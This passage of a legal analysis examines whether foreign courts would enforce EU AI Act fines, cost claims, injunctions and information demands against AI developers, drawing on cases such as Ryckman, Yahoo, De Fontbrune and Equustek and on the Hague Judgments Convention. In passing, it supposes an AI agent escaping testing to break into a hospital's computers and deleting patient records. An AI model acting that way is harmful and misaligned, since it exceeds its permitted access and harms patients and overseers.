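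Lack of personal jurisdiction (authority over the particular defendant) is a better defence for some developers than for others. Under US constitutional standards, an American judge would ask whether the developer had enough meaningful contact with the place that fined it. A company that sells subscriptions to Europeans has sought out European business, and the fine arises from that business. The argument that contact was insufficient is much stronger for a company that only posts a free model online, where some Europeans download it. Kastlová doubts that Locatefamily.com, the American website that the Dutch authority fined, had sufficient contact with the Netherlands. The US Supreme Court has not said how its test applies to business done over the internet.

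Under the uniform act, a defendant that voluntarily appeared in a foreign court generally can't later object that the court lacked jurisdiction, unless it appeared only to contest jurisdiction or to protect property from seizure. A developer that contests the merits of the fine in Luxembourg therefore risks losing this defence. Ignoring the case would preserve the defence but let the fine become final. The Commission might also argue that the developer accepted European jurisdiction by appointing an authorised representative. That argument is doubtful, because agreeing to answer a regulator's questions is different from agreeing in advance that a foreign court may decide a dispute.

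The last defence is public policy, which lets a court refuse a judgment that is "repugnant" to the policy of the state or of the United States. A difference between the two countries' laws is not enough. California's SB 53 regulates the catastrophic risks of advanced models, so a developer there would struggle to argue that the AI Act's duties on systemic risk are repugnant. A fine over what a chatbot is allowed to say would be more vulnerable to this defence, because the Constitution protects free speech. Kastlová thinks a similar local law would strengthen a foreign regulator's appeal to comity, but doubts it would be enough to get a penalty enforced.

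### Money that foreign regulators have recovered

The most useful American precedent for a regulator is *Alberta Securities Commission v. Ryckman*. In 1996 the Alberta commission found that Lawrence Ryckman had taken part in a scheme to create a misleading appearance of trading in a company's shares. It restricted his trading and ordered him to pay nearly $500,000 in costs, but did not fine him. Ryckman moved to Arizona the following year. The commission filed its order with a Canadian court, which turned it into a judgment, and then sued in Arizona. In 2001 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the decision to recognise the judgment, which it described as a money judgment for investigation expenses.

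Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2015) describes how the commission then took its Arizona judgment to Delaware, using the simpler procedure for judgments from other American states. The US Constitution requires states to give effect to one another's judgments, but not to foreign ones. A foreign regulator that wins in one state can therefore pursue assets in the other 49 much more easily.

Kastlová thinks *Ryckman* supports claims by foreign regulators as long as the money is not a penalty and the debtor has had a fair hearing. She points out that Alberta's procedure resembled a trial, with testimony, a hearing panel and a right of appeal. The case was easier than most AI cases would be because Ryckman had lived in Canada, so nobody could seriously doubt Alberta's authority over him.

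In *Lathigee v. British Columbia Securities Commission* (2020), another Canadian regulator recovered more than its costs. It had ordered a fraudster to give up the money he had obtained through the fraud. He argued that this was a penalty, but the Nevada Supreme Court disagreed because British Columbia's securities law had a procedure through which defrauded investors could claim the money. The court also relied on comity and noted that Canadian courts had enforced similar orders for the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This second ground may not help Europeans much, because the court gave special weight to the close cooperation between Canada and the United States against securities fraud.

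Courts outside the United States have made similar distinctions. In *United States v. Ivey*, the American government had cleaned up a toxic waste site in Michigan and won judgments for the cost against an Ontario businessman and his companies. An Ontario court enforced the judgments in 1995, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld that decision the next year. The claim rested on a public environmental statute, but the sum was based on the clean-up's cost, much as it would be if a neighbour had sued over pollution.

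English judges have moved in the same direction. In *Schemmer v Property Resources Ltd* (1975), a US court had appointed a receiver under American securities law to take control of assets in London, and the English court refused to help him because it regarded that law as penal. But in *SEC v Manterfield* (2009), the English Court of Appeal upheld an order freezing an alleged fraudster's assets to support the SEC's case in Massachusetts. The SEC wanted to recover money for investors, and the judges focused on that purpose rather than on who was suing. The order only preserved the assets until the American court decided the case, which is a smaller step than handing them over.

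### Could an AI law claim costs instead?

These cases suggest how a legislature might write an AI law whose claims foreign courts are more likely to enforce. The law could make a developer repay what public bodies actually spent because of an incident. If an AI agent escaped from testing and broke into a hospital's computers, the developer might have to pay for the public incident response team's hours, outside experts, and the restoration of the hospital's systems. A tribunal would have to set the amount after a hearing, with a right of appeal to a court. The law could also let victims claim from any profits the developer had to give up, as investors can in British Columbia.

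The regulator should bill its costs separately from any fine. The uniform act excludes a judgment only "to the extent" that it is a penalty, so an American court could enforce the costs and ignore the fine. If the regulator asked for a single sum covering both, it might get nothing.

Article 101 of the AI Act provides only for fines, so the Commission could not use it to claim back its costs. Even if the EU changed the law, the sums would probably be small. If all 40 of the AI Office's safety staff worked on one case for a year, at an assumed cost of €150,000 each, the investigation would cost €6 million. That is a hundredth of the maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and it would hardly deter a company of that size. Clean-up costs after a serious incident could be far higher.

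A court might also reject a claim that isn't labeled as a fine or tax if it would enforce one indirectly. Canada sued tobacco companies in the United States over a smuggling scheme, claiming its law enforcement costs as well as the lost taxes. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2001 because it would have indirectly enforced Canadian tax law. The European Community later brought a similar case and lost. English courts also consider who would benefit from the claim. In *QRS 1 ApS v Frandsen* (1999), a Danish liquidator sued for money that a company's owner had allegedly stripped from it, and lost because the Danish tax authorities were the only creditor.

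The tobacco cases are probably the greatest threat to a cost claim. *Ryckman* supports such a claim, but it is a state appeals court decision that judges elsewhere don't have to follow. A claim for the cost of repairing a particular hospital's computers would be safer than one for investigators' salaries, because it looks more like compensation for damage. It would resemble *Ivey*, where the government had paid to repair something the defendants were responsible for. A claim over a failure to file a safety report would be weak, because the breach may have damaged nothing, leaving only the cost of enforcing the law.

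### Why courts keep the rule, and the case against it

The main argument for refusing is that collecting a foreign fine violates sovereignty by letting another government exercise power on the court's territory. Hemler replies that the foreign government exercises no power there. The local court applies the foreign law because its own law requires it to, as when it enforces a contract governed by foreign law, and its own state can end the practice at any time.

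A second justification is that courts enforcing some foreign penalties would have to explain why they rejected others, which could offend the governments concerned. Learned Hand, the judge who later wrote the *Alcoa* decision, argued in a 1929 tax case that examining another state's public order could "seriously embarrass" that state and was beyond a court's powers. An Irish judge in a 1950s tax case, quoted in Mondaq's *The Revenue Rule in Tax Law*, concluded that "safety lies only in universal rejection."

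American judges already risk embarrassing foreign states in other cases. They routinely assess foreign laws and legal systems, and sometimes find them below American standards (Clopton 2016, *Judging Foreign States*). The uniform act even requires a court to refuse a judgment from a country whose courts are not impartial. Finding that a country has no fair courts seems at least as embarrassing as declining to collect its fine.

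Hand's point about the powers of courts is harder to dismiss, because the United States helps foreign governments with penalties when its executive branch agrees. Under a 2000 statute, foreign governments can ask the Attorney General to seek enforcement of certain confiscation judgments, and the Attorney General decides whether to take the request to court. In *Pasquantino v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of men who had smuggled liquor into Canada to avoid Canadian taxes. American prosecutors had brought the case under American law, so the government had already weighed the diplomatic consequences. Neither route would let the Commission collect a fine under the AI Act, but Congress could create one that would.

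*Breaking the Public Law Taboo* (2002), by the American law professor William Dodge, is the best-known case for change. It argues that courts should drop the rule for countries that would do the same in return. Reciprocity answers the objection that a state gains nothing by collecting foreign fines if nobody collects its own. It would also help regulators against companies that break the law in one country and keep their money in another.

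Courts have not treated reciprocity as the deciding factor. *Foreign Public Law and the Colour of Comity* (2023) asks why, if reciprocity is the only plausible justification for the rule, common law courts pay so little attention to how the other country applies it. Courts do sometimes mention reciprocity, as a US federal appeals court did when British Columbia tried to collect a tax in the United States. The court noted that the province's courts would not enforce an American tax judgment. On that reasoning, each side could keep refusing because the other does.

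There is also some doubt that reciprocity works as an incentive. When NCCUSL drafted the 2005 act, it considered requiring reciprocity for ordinary money judgments but decided against it, because it found too little evidence that the requirement would persuade other countries to enforce more American judgments. Dodge's proposal is different because a foreign government that agreed to reciprocity would gain enforcement that American courts now refuse, whereas the requirement NCCUSL considered would have restricted enforcement that was already available.

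An agreement between the United States and Europe to collect each other's AI fines would mostly benefit Europe. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so European regulators would often need American courts to collect fines, while American regulators would seldom need European courts. The United States would therefore have little reason to agree to a deal covering AI alone. It would gain more from a deal that also covered tax, antitrust and securities penalties, because American authorities have more of those to collect abroad.

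## Do treaties or cooperation agreements make fines collectable abroad?

Courts refuse to collect foreign penalties unless a statute or treaty requires them to, so a regulator's lawyer would look for a treaty. The obvious candidate is the 2019 *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments*, usually called the Hague Judgments Convention. It comes from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation that drafts treaties on private disputes with links to more than one country.

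The Convention's main rule, in Article 4, is that courts in each contracting state must recognise and enforce judgments from the others without re-examining the merits. They may refuse only on grounds the Convention provides. A regulator that could bring its fine under this rule would no longer depend on comity.

### Why the Hague Judgments Convention leaves out fines

The first obstacle is Article 1(1), which limits the Convention to "civil or commercial matters" and excludes revenue, customs and administrative matters. In its explanatory report, which does not bind courts, the HCCH explains that the main test is whether the claim arises from a party's use of governmental powers, including regulatory ones, that ordinary people lack. If it does, the Convention does not apply. A typical sign of such powers is that an authority can enforce its claim through administrative proceedings without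 going to court. The HCCH gives the examples of health and safety authorities and financial supervisors that order companies to follow regulatory requirements.

A fine under the AI Act fits that description closely. Getting a court to confirm the fine would not help the Commission, because the exclusion also covers judgments that enforce such orders or decide appeals against them. Renaming the fine would not help either, because the court receiving the request must classify the fine in light of the Convention's aims rather than any country's own definitions. The negotiators added the words "revenue, customs or administrative" partly for countries that draw no firm line between public and private law, such as England, where "civil" can mean everything that is not criminal.

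Article 2 excludes privacy, defamation and intellectual property, and so many of the private disputes that AI is likely to cause. The Convention would not help a patient whose medical history a chatbot disclosed, a politician whom it falsely accused of a crime, or a novelist suing for copyright infringement because a developer trained a model on her books. The HCCH explains that privacy and defamation are excluded because they involve freedom of expression, a sensitive and often constitutional matter for many countries. Despite the privacy exclusion, the Convention still covers contracts between businesses on the protection of personal data.

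The treaty also excludes law enforcement activities, from investigations to prosecutions. Most judgments about them would fail the test in Article 1 anyway. The negotiators listed them separately in case countries disagreed about which acts count as an exercise of state power.

Antitrust was more contentious. Some delegations wanted to include all private antitrust claims, since competition laws around the world have largely the same aims. Others wanted to exclude the whole subject, partly because they feared that one country's rules would affect conduct in another. The compromise covers judgments on price fixing, bid rigging, output limits and market sharing, but only if the conduct and its effect both occurred in the country that gave the judgment. If companies agreed in California to raise prices in Europe, a European customer's award against them would probably fall outside the Convention.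 The Convention therefore doesn't require courts to enforce antitrust judgments based on effects alone, the basis on which *Alcoa* applied American law. It also excludes decisions that competition authorities make using their public powers, whatever the conduct.

### When a government agency may use the Convention

Article 2(4) may help a regulator because it provides that a judgment does not fall outside the Convention merely because a government agency was a party. According to the HCCH, the test is whether the agency acted as a private person would. A private person must be able to engage in the conduct behind the claim, suffer the injury and obtain the same kind of remedy.

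A ministry's lawsuit for a refund on a chatbot that never worked easily passes this test. A fine for refusing access to a model does not, because private people have no general right to inspect a developer's model and cannot fine anyone for refusing.

The test also helps sort the cost claims that a legislature might write into an AI law. A public hospital's claim for repairs could qualify, but a regulator's claim for its investigators' salaries probably could not, because the regulator incurred the expense by using its public powers. The Convention is probably narrower here than American case law, because the Canadian order enforced in *Lathigee* came from a regulator exercising regulatory powers. The HCCH accepts claims that an agency brings on behalf of consumers or investors, as long as the agency does not use such powers.

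Article 19 lets a state narrow even this opening by declaring that it will not apply the Convention to judgments from cases in which the state or its agencies took part. Other states may then refuse the declaring state's judgments to the same extent. No declaration in a July 2026 copy of the HCCH's list of parties uses this option.

Under Article 3, a judgment must also be a decision on the merits by a court. The HCCH takes "court" to mean a body that belongs to a state's judicial system and exercises judicial functions, which excludes administrative authorities. This is stricter than the American uniform act, whose drafters accepted that a competent government tribunal might count. An order freezing a defendant's assets until trial is not a judgment under the Convention either, so a claimant who fears a developer will move its money must rely on national law.

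The negotiators left open whether the Convention covers the daily penalties that courts in some countries impose on defendants who disobey an order. In some of these countries the money goes to the state, and in others to the person who won the case. The HCCH says this difference may affect whether the Convention covers the penalty, but the final negotiating session did not discuss it. Even if the Convention does cover these penalties, it is unlikely to help a regulator much, because the underlying order would still have to concern a civil or commercial matter.

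A court can still refuse to enforce a judgment that passes all these tests. Article 7 allows refusal if enforcement would be manifestly incompatible with the public policy of the court's country, and it expressly mentions infringements of that country's security or sovereignty. A government that considered its leading AI developer a strategic asset might try to invoke that wording, though the judge would decide whether it applied. Article 10 also lets a court refuse to enforce any part of a damages award that does not compensate for actual loss, so it could refuse to enforce a regulator's fine even in the unlikely event that the regulator persuaded it to treat the fine as damages.

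### An injured worker's claim

Victims have a better chance than regulators of using the Convention, but their ability to enforce a judgment against a foreign AI developer is far from certain. Suppose a warehouse in Lyon uses robots controlled by software that a London company designed. One robot mistakes a worker's hand for a parcel and crushes it. She sues the London company in France and wins €300,000 for medical costs, lost wages and pain. The company has no assets in France, so she takes the judgment to an English court.

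Her case meets the Convention's initial requirements if she began her lawsuit on or after 1 July 2025, when the Convention took effect between France and the United Kingdom (Article 16). Her claim against a private company is civil, none of the exclusions in Article 2 applies, and a French court decided the merits.

The main difficulty is Article 5, which requires one of several connections between the case and the court that decided it. Having the company's seat, central administration or principal place of business in France would be enough, but all three are in London. A French branch would also be enough if the claim arose from its activities, but a French subsidiary would not. The worker has no contract with the developer, so she can't use the rule for contracts performed in France.

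A defendant that argues its case without contesting the court's jurisdiction normally provides the necessary connection, unless an objection would clearly have failed under that court's law. French courts generally accept cases about injuries suffered in France, so an objection would probably have been hopeless. The London company could therefore have defended itself in Lyon and still disputed the connection in England.

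That leaves Article 5(1)(j), the rule for death, physical injury and damage to tangible property. It applies if "the act or omission directly causing such harm" occurred in the country that gave the judgment, wherever the harm itself occurred. The company would argue that its mistake was a design error its engineers made in London. An HCCH example supports this argument. A foreign manufacturer's product injures someone in the country where the victim sues, and the HCCH accepts that the judgment may not qualify if the relevant act was defective design or production in the manufacturer's own country.

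The worker's best reply is to base her claim on a failure to warn. The HCCH notes that such a failure arguably occurs where people buy or use the product, in this case Lyon. She would have to make that argument in the French lawsuit, because the English court looks at what the French judgment decided. Even then, results could vary by country, since some may treat the place of an omission as a question of law rather than fact.

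Because the robot chooses its own actions, she might also argue that the harmful act was its movement, which happened in Lyon. But the developer's liability rests on what the developer did or failed to do, so a court would probably look for a human decision behind the movement. She could point to an act in France if the company's engineers had adjusted the robots on site, but the company would have the stronger case if it controlled them from a server in London.

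The rule also excludes losses that have no connection to physical injury or tangible property. If an AI agent deleted a hospital's patient records, the hospital might be unable to use the rule because it had lost only data. An investor who lost money on a chatbot's advice could not use it either.

If the judgment does not meet Article 5, the worker can still rely on ordinary English law, because Article 15 leaves national rules in place. But the English rules on presence that protected Cape in the asbestos case would probably protect this company too. She would be safer suing in London from the start. An English judgment would satisfy Article 5 because the company has its seat in England, and she could then use the Convention to pursue its assets in Germany or Spain.

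Suppose the French court had also ordered the company to pay her an extra sum as punishment. The award would probably still be civil. The rapporteurs' commentary on an earlier draft treaty, republished in HCCH's *Supporting Documents for Information Document No 4* (2016), treats punitive damages as civil as long as the money goes to the claimant and not the state. But under Article 10, the English court could enforce the €300,000 and refuse the extra sum.

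### The countries that have joined

If the software company had its headquarters in San Francisco, the worker could not use the Convention in California. The United States signed it on 2 March 2022 but has not ratified it, so American courts have no duty to apply it. China has neither signed nor joined it, according to a September 2026 copy of the Dutch government's treaty record, Verdragenbank's *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*. The record does not list South Korea, Japan or Canada either.

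The Convention took effect for the EU and Ukraine on 1 September 2023, for Uruguay on 1 October 2024 and for the United Kingdom on 1 July 2025. Albania and Montenegro followed on 1 March 2026 and Andorra on 1 June 2026. The EU joined for all its members except Denmark. Costa Rica, Israel, Kosovo, North Macedonia, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified.

The Convention's current parties include few home states of leading AI developers. Only two of the notable models in the AI Index's count for 2025 came from places where the Convention applies, so even private claims against developers will seldom benefit from it. Kessedjian (2020) predicted that the Convention would apply to very few situations in any field, partly because it excludes disputes covered by an arbitration clause, which companies often put in their contracts.

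American ratification would help some people with private claims against American developers, but it would not help the Commission collect a fine, because Article 1 would still exclude the fine.

### Agreements that do reach penalties

States can agree to collect each other's penalties. EU members did so in Framework Decision 2005/214, a 2005 law on the mutual recognition of financial penalties. An authority in one member state sends the decision imposing the penalty, with a standard certificate, to another member state where the penalized person or company lives, has its registered seat, or has property or income. The second state must normally collect the money as if the penalty were its own.

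The law covers fines for criminal offences and some administrative fines, provided the person fined could have taken the case to a court with jurisdiction in criminal matters. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that condition broadly in *Baláž* (2013), which concerned a €220 Austrian fine on a Czech lorry driver who had ignored a road sign. It ruled that a qualifying court may also hear non-criminal cases, but its procedure must have the essential features of a criminal one.

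This could matter for national fines under the AI Act. If a Spanish authority fined an American chatbot company that had money only in the Netherlands, it might ask the Dutch authorities to collect. Their duty to do so would depend partly on what kind of court could review the fine. The EU treaties already make the Commission's fines enforceable in every member state, so the Commission does not need the Framework Decision. Neither route can be used to collect from assets in California.

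Under the Framework Decision, the state that collects a fine keeps the money unless the two states agree otherwise. A similar term would give the United States something in return for collecting European AI fines, although the money would come from its own companies. The term would also weaken the suspicion that European regulators fine American companies to raise revenue.

Australia and New Zealand have a comparable arrangement for regulatory penalties. They signed an agreement on court proceedings and regulatory enforcement in 2008, and the implementing laws took effect in October 2013. A party with a civil judgment from one country can register it in the other, even if the judgment imposes a civil penalty. The arrangement also covers criminal fines under certain regulatory laws. A court can refuse to enforce a registered judgment on public policy grounds, but it does not review the original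 court's jurisdiction as it would for a judgment from another country.

This kind of arrangement suits regulators that ask a court to impose a penalty, as Australian regulators commonly do. The Commission imposes its own fines, so it would need either a differently worded arrangement or a court judgment that the other country agreed to accept.

Both arrangements grew out of broader existing relationships. EU members share rules on fundamental rights, a large body of regulation and a court that can settle disputes about the Framework Decision. Australia and New Zealand have similar legal systems and have had a free trade agreement since 1983. Each government could expect its partners' penalties usually to come from a fair process and to punish conduct that it also disapproved of. Europe and the United States also have much of this in common, but their AI rules differ more, and they have no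 shared court.

The closest American example, Article 14.7 of the US-Australia Free Trade Agreement, in force since 2005, does not cover fines. It covers money judgments that certain consumer and financial regulators win for people who have suffered loss through fraud or deception. Under it, courts should generally not reject such a judgment as penal, fiscal or based on foreign public law. This supports the same kind of claim that succeeded in *Lathigee*, and a similar clause for AI could help a regulator return money to customers whom a developer had misled about safety.

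The United States has gone further with taxes, agreeing to help a few countries, including Canada and France, collect unpaid tax despite the old rule against doing so. But its treaty with Canada generally does not require it to collect from its own citizens or from companies formed under American law. An AI agreement with the same exception would be almost useless to the Commission, because the exception would cover the companies the Commission most needs help collecting from.

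### Help from regulators and prosecutors

Regulators can also cooperate without a treaty. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has signed memoranda with the Dutch and Irish data protection authorities on helping each other enforce the law. Kastlová explains that these memoranda are not legally binding and cover only conduct that both countries prohibit. The FTC has also joined the Global Cooperation Arrangement for Privacy Enforcement, which is open to data protection authorities worldwide and allows voluntary joint investigations.

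These arrangements can help a regulator learn what happened inside a company, but they do not make a foreign fine collectable. At most, the FTC might open its own case under American law, and any payment would result from that case. But many duties in the AI Act have no clear equivalent in the laws the FTC enforces. A false public promise about safety testing might count as deception, while refusing to give the European Commission access to a model probably would not.

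Under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, American companies that want to receive personal data from Europe certify that they will follow the framework's principles, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against those that fail to do so. According to Kastlová, the FTC can't inspect a company's premises but can compel it to produce documents and can ask a court to enforce the demand. The companies commit only to the framework's principles, not to the GDPR as a whole, and European authorities cannot use the framework to collect penalties they have already imposed.

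Under a similar framework for AI, developers could certify that they will follow agreed safety practices in return for easier access to the European market. Enforcement would depend on the FTC's willingness to bring cases, and companies could choose not to certify.

Mutual legal assistance treaties are stronger because they bind governments to help each other in criminal cases, for example by obtaining documents and taking witness statements. Kastlová writes that a data protection authority could benefit only if the breach amounted to a crime. The EU-US agreement on mutual legal assistance extends to some administrative authorities, but only when they investigate with a view to prosecution or a referral to prosecutors.

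That rules out most cases under the AI Act, since a late safety report or an incomplete answer to the AI Office is normally an administrative matter. A serious incident, however, could involve a crime. If someone deliberately used an AI agent to break into a European hospital's computers, prosecutors investigating the break-in could seek evidence from the agent's American developer through these channels. The AI Office could not use their request simply to collect a fine.

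### What AI agreements provide

The most prominent AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, has no clause requiring one party to collect another's fines or recognise its regulators' decisions. It requires parties to provide remedies for human rights violations involving AI, set up oversight and cooperate, including by exchanging information. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it that day.

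Two other well-known agreements are weaker still and give regulators no way to collect fines abroad. One is a memorandum the British and American governments signed in 2024 on testing advanced AI models together. The other is the G7 countries' 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, which is voluntary.

Governments that wanted to collect each other's AI fines could borrow much of the wording from existing arrangements. They could list the AI laws covered, require a full appeal to an independent court and let the collecting state keep some of the money. Agreeing on which breaches deserve a penalty would be harder. Governments could most easily start with duties that both sides already impose, such as reporting serious safety incidents, because neither would then have to punish its own companies for something it allows at home.

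## Are orders, information demands and damages awards easier to enforce abroad than fines?

AI safety rules mostly require work at the developer's headquarters, such as testing the model, letting outsiders evaluate it, handing over documents and protecting the weights from theft. A fine only punishes a failure to do these things. If American courts won't enforce a foreign regulator's fine, the regulator might ask one of them to order the developer to do the required work.

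American courts may enforce a foreign order to do something, but they don't have to. The uniform act on foreign judgments covers only judgments that grant or deny a sum of money, so the decision on other orders rests on comity. A regulator has even less chance in England, where courts have traditionally enforced foreign judgments only for a definite sum of money.

There are few precedents for enforcing injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) from other countries. Federal judges who looked for California decisions on the subject in 2006 found only one. In *In re Stephanie M.* (1994), a Mexican court had appointed a guardian for a child and authorised the guardian to take the child to Mexico. California's Supreme Court accepted that the state's courts could enforce such an order out of comity (respect for foreign courts), but refused to enforce this one because the order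 conflicted with California's public policy.

Kastlová calls the prospects of enforcing a data protection authority's order in an American court uncertain at best, and says the order would have to meet essentially the same requirements as a money judgment. It must be final, result from a fair procedure and not punish anyone. Even then, the court decides what remedy to grant. A judge asked to give the AI Office access to a model might decide that a written summary of the developer's safety tests was enough.

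### The French order against Yahoo

In April 2000, users were auctioning Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's American website. French criminal law forbids displaying such items. LICRA, a French anti-racism association, wrote to Yahoo's California headquarters and gave the company eight days to stop, but sued in Paris five days after the date on the letter. A Jewish students' union soon joined the case. Yahoo's French subsidiary ran a separate site that followed French law, but anyone in France could also visit yahoo.com.

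In May the Paris court ordered Yahoo to block access from France to the auctions and to pages that defended Nazism or denied its crimes. It threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. Yahoo replied that full compliance was technically impossible. The court consulted three experts, who estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of its users in France, as it already did to show them advertisements in French. Two of the experts thought that asking auction users their nationality would raise the figure to almost 90%. In November the court gave Yahoo three months to comply and changed the penalty to 100,000 francs a day, or about €15,000.

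Yahoo sued the two French groups in California instead of pursuing an appeal in France, and asked a federal judge to declare the orders unenforceable in the United States. The judge did so in 2001 on free speech grounds, and the groups appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

In *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case without deciding whether the French court's orders were enforceable. Six of the eleven judges voted to dismiss. Three of them thought it was too early to decide, since the French court had not imposed a penalty and might be satisfied with what Yahoo had already done. The other three thought that the California court had no authority over the French groups. The remaining five judges wanted to decide the case.

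Judge William Fletcher's opinion for the three judges who found the case premature is still useful to regulators. He stressed that the French orders covered only users in France. If they had also required Yahoo to block Americans, he wrote, it would have been "a different and much easier case", and he would have been inclined to find that they violated the First Amendment. He also thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that any American court would enforce the daily penalty, because the French court had applied the penal code to protect public order and the money would have gone to the state.

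Yahoo changed its auction rules in early 2001 to ban items that glorified hate groups, though it still allowed copies of *Mein Kampf* and Nazi-era coins and stamps. It said the French court orders had nothing to do with the change. The French groups said they would not seek a penalty as long as Yahoo kept to its new rules, but they reserved the right to enforce the orders in France. The orders may have influenced Yahoo even though they were probably unenforceable in California, but Yahoo's denial makes that impossible to prove.

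Fletcher's distinction between French and American users is hard to apply to many AI safety duties. A developer can't secure a model's weights for France alone, the way it can block a chatbot there, so complying with a European security order would change how the company operates everywhere. That alone would not make the order repugnant to American policy, because securing the weights restricts nobody's speech. An order to change what the model tells users worldwide would be much more vulnerable to a repugnancy challenge.

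### The Picasso photographs

Ten years later, the same appeals court allowed a Frenchman to enforce a penalty of this type, which French law calls an *astreinte*. Yves Sicre de Fontbrune owned the rights to a catalogue of photographs of Picasso's works. Alan Wofsy, an American art editor, reproduced some of the photographs in books he offered for sale in Paris. In 2001 a French appeals court awarded de Fontbrune 800,000 francs in damages and ordered Wofsy to stop using the photographs, with a penalty of 10,000 francs for each violation. De Fontbrune later found the books on sale again, and in 2012 a French judge awarded him €2 million for the violations.

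A federal judge in California refused to enforce the award because he considered it a penalty. The Ninth Circuit's *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016) reversed that decision. It applied a test from California case law that asks:

- whether the award is meant to compensate someone or to punish an offence against the public
- whether the money goes to a private person or the state
- whether the case was a civil lawsuit or enforced penal law
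- whether the sum was a mandatory fine or multiplier

None of these factors is decisive, but all four favoured de Fontbrune. The order protected his copyright, he was to receive the money, he had won it in a civil lawsuit, and the French judge had been free to set the amount. In *Yahoo*, by contrast, the court had enforced a criminal prohibition to protect public order, and the state would have kept the money. The weakest part of his case was that the €2 million did not correspond to any measured loss, and the French courts had awarded damages separately. The judges compared the award to civil contempt in American law, which pressures a defendant into obeying an order for the other side's benefit.

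A daily penalty for refusing the AI Office access to a model would be much more like the one in *Yahoo*, since it would protect the public and go to a public authority. Paying it to a private group might not make it easier to enforce abroad. Fletcher wrote that a civil remedy is still penal if a member of the public sues on behalf of the whole community over a public wrong. A legislature would do better to give the claim to someone with a private interest at stake. For example, a hospital that had entrusted its patient records to a developer could obtain an order requiring the developer to secure them, and collect the penalty if the developer disobeyed.

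Another California case suggests that a developer might have to pay for a foreign fine indirectly. A Korean court had ordered the former chief executive of Hyundai Securities to reimburse the company for a criminal fine. A California appeals court held that the rule against enforcing foreign fines did not bar enforcement of this judgment, because it compensated the company for its loss. If a European distributor paid a fine that was an American developer's fault and won reimbursement in a European court, the distributor could make the same argument in California.

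De Fontbrune died during the first appeal, and his family continued the case. Another trial judge then refused enforcement, this time because French law lacked a fair use defence, according to the US Copyright Office's *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2022). Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without permission, partly to protect free expression. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit reversed this decision too, 21 years after the original French order. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fair Use, the First Amendment, and the Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* explains that Wofsy had to prove his defence, and that it was "highly debatable" whether fair use would have covered the photographs even in the United States.

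### Why Google obeyed and Datalink did not

Equustek, a Canadian maker of networking devices for industrial machines, accused its distributor Datalink of using its trade secrets to build a rival product. Datalink disobeyed several court orders, left British Columbia and kept selling the product online from an unknown location. Equustek then sought an order against Google because its search results were leading customers to Datalink's websites.

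In *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. A British Columbia court had issued the order in June 2014, after Google removed more than 300 of the sites from its Canadian results only. Google complied but appealed. The Supreme Court reasoned that a judge with authority over a company may restrain its conduct anywhere in the world if that is necessary to make the order effective. An order limited to Canada would have done little, because most of Datalink's sales were outside the country. Google did business in British Columbia through search and advertising, and by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, it no longer disputed that the province's courts had authority over it.

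A month later Google sued in California, where Equustek chose not to defend the case. In *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily barred enforcement of the Canadian order in November and made its ruling final in December. The court relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people publish, and did not consider Google's arguments about free speech and comity. Section 230 would probably not help an AI developer resist an order to hand over its safety tests, because those are the developer's own documents.

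Google then asked the Canadian court to lift its order. Justice Smith of the Supreme Court of British Columbia refused in *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack* (2018). No American law required Google to list Datalink's websites, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking American law. The California ruling prevented enforcement in American courts, but it did not limit what a Canadian court could require of a company that did business in the province.

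Google had won in its home state but still had to obey to keep doing business in Canada without defying the courts there. Datalink had left Canada and kept creating new websites to evade the orders. A developer that sells subscriptions through a Canadian office is in a position like Google's, while one that publishes its model online from abroad and has no staff, property or customers in Canada is closer to Datalink's.

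### Getting evidence from abroad

A regulator also needs evidence, but it can't send inspectors abroad without the other country's consent, even if the developer agrees. Kastlová concludes that this rule applies to data protection authorities despite their independence from their governments, because they are still part of the executive and their actions count as those of the state. The GDPR also confines each authority's powers to the territory of its own member state.

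Officials can ask the developer for documents or remote access without travelling abroad, as the AI Office does with its information requests. The regulator can fine a developer that refuses, but if the developer has no assets in Europe, this fine will be as hard to collect as any other.

The regulator can also draw an adverse inference, which means deciding the case on the evidence it has and assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the developer. Trade authorities do something similar when foreign exporters ignore their questions about dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices). An AI regulator might infer from a developer's silence that it has no adequate plan for containing its agents. But this works better for establishing a breach than for learning how a model behaves. If nobody outside the company has tested whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the regulator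 can't find out from the developer's silence.

Under Section 1782, a federal statute, American courts can order people and companies in the United States to provide documents or testimony for use before a foreign tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that the European Commission counts as a tribunal when it decides competition cases. The AI Office could argue that the same is true when the Commission decides whether a developer has broken the AI Act. The court could refuse the request, and the statute covers evidence, not new safety tests. Still, this is more promising than asking an American court to enforce the AI Office's own order, because the judge would be using a power that Congress has expressly granted.

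The regulator's remaining option is to demand records from a local affiliate, such as a subsidiary or branch. It can enforce that demand under its own law, but the affiliate may not have the most useful records. A sales office in London probably has customer complaints and contracts, while the safety test results may be in San Francisco.

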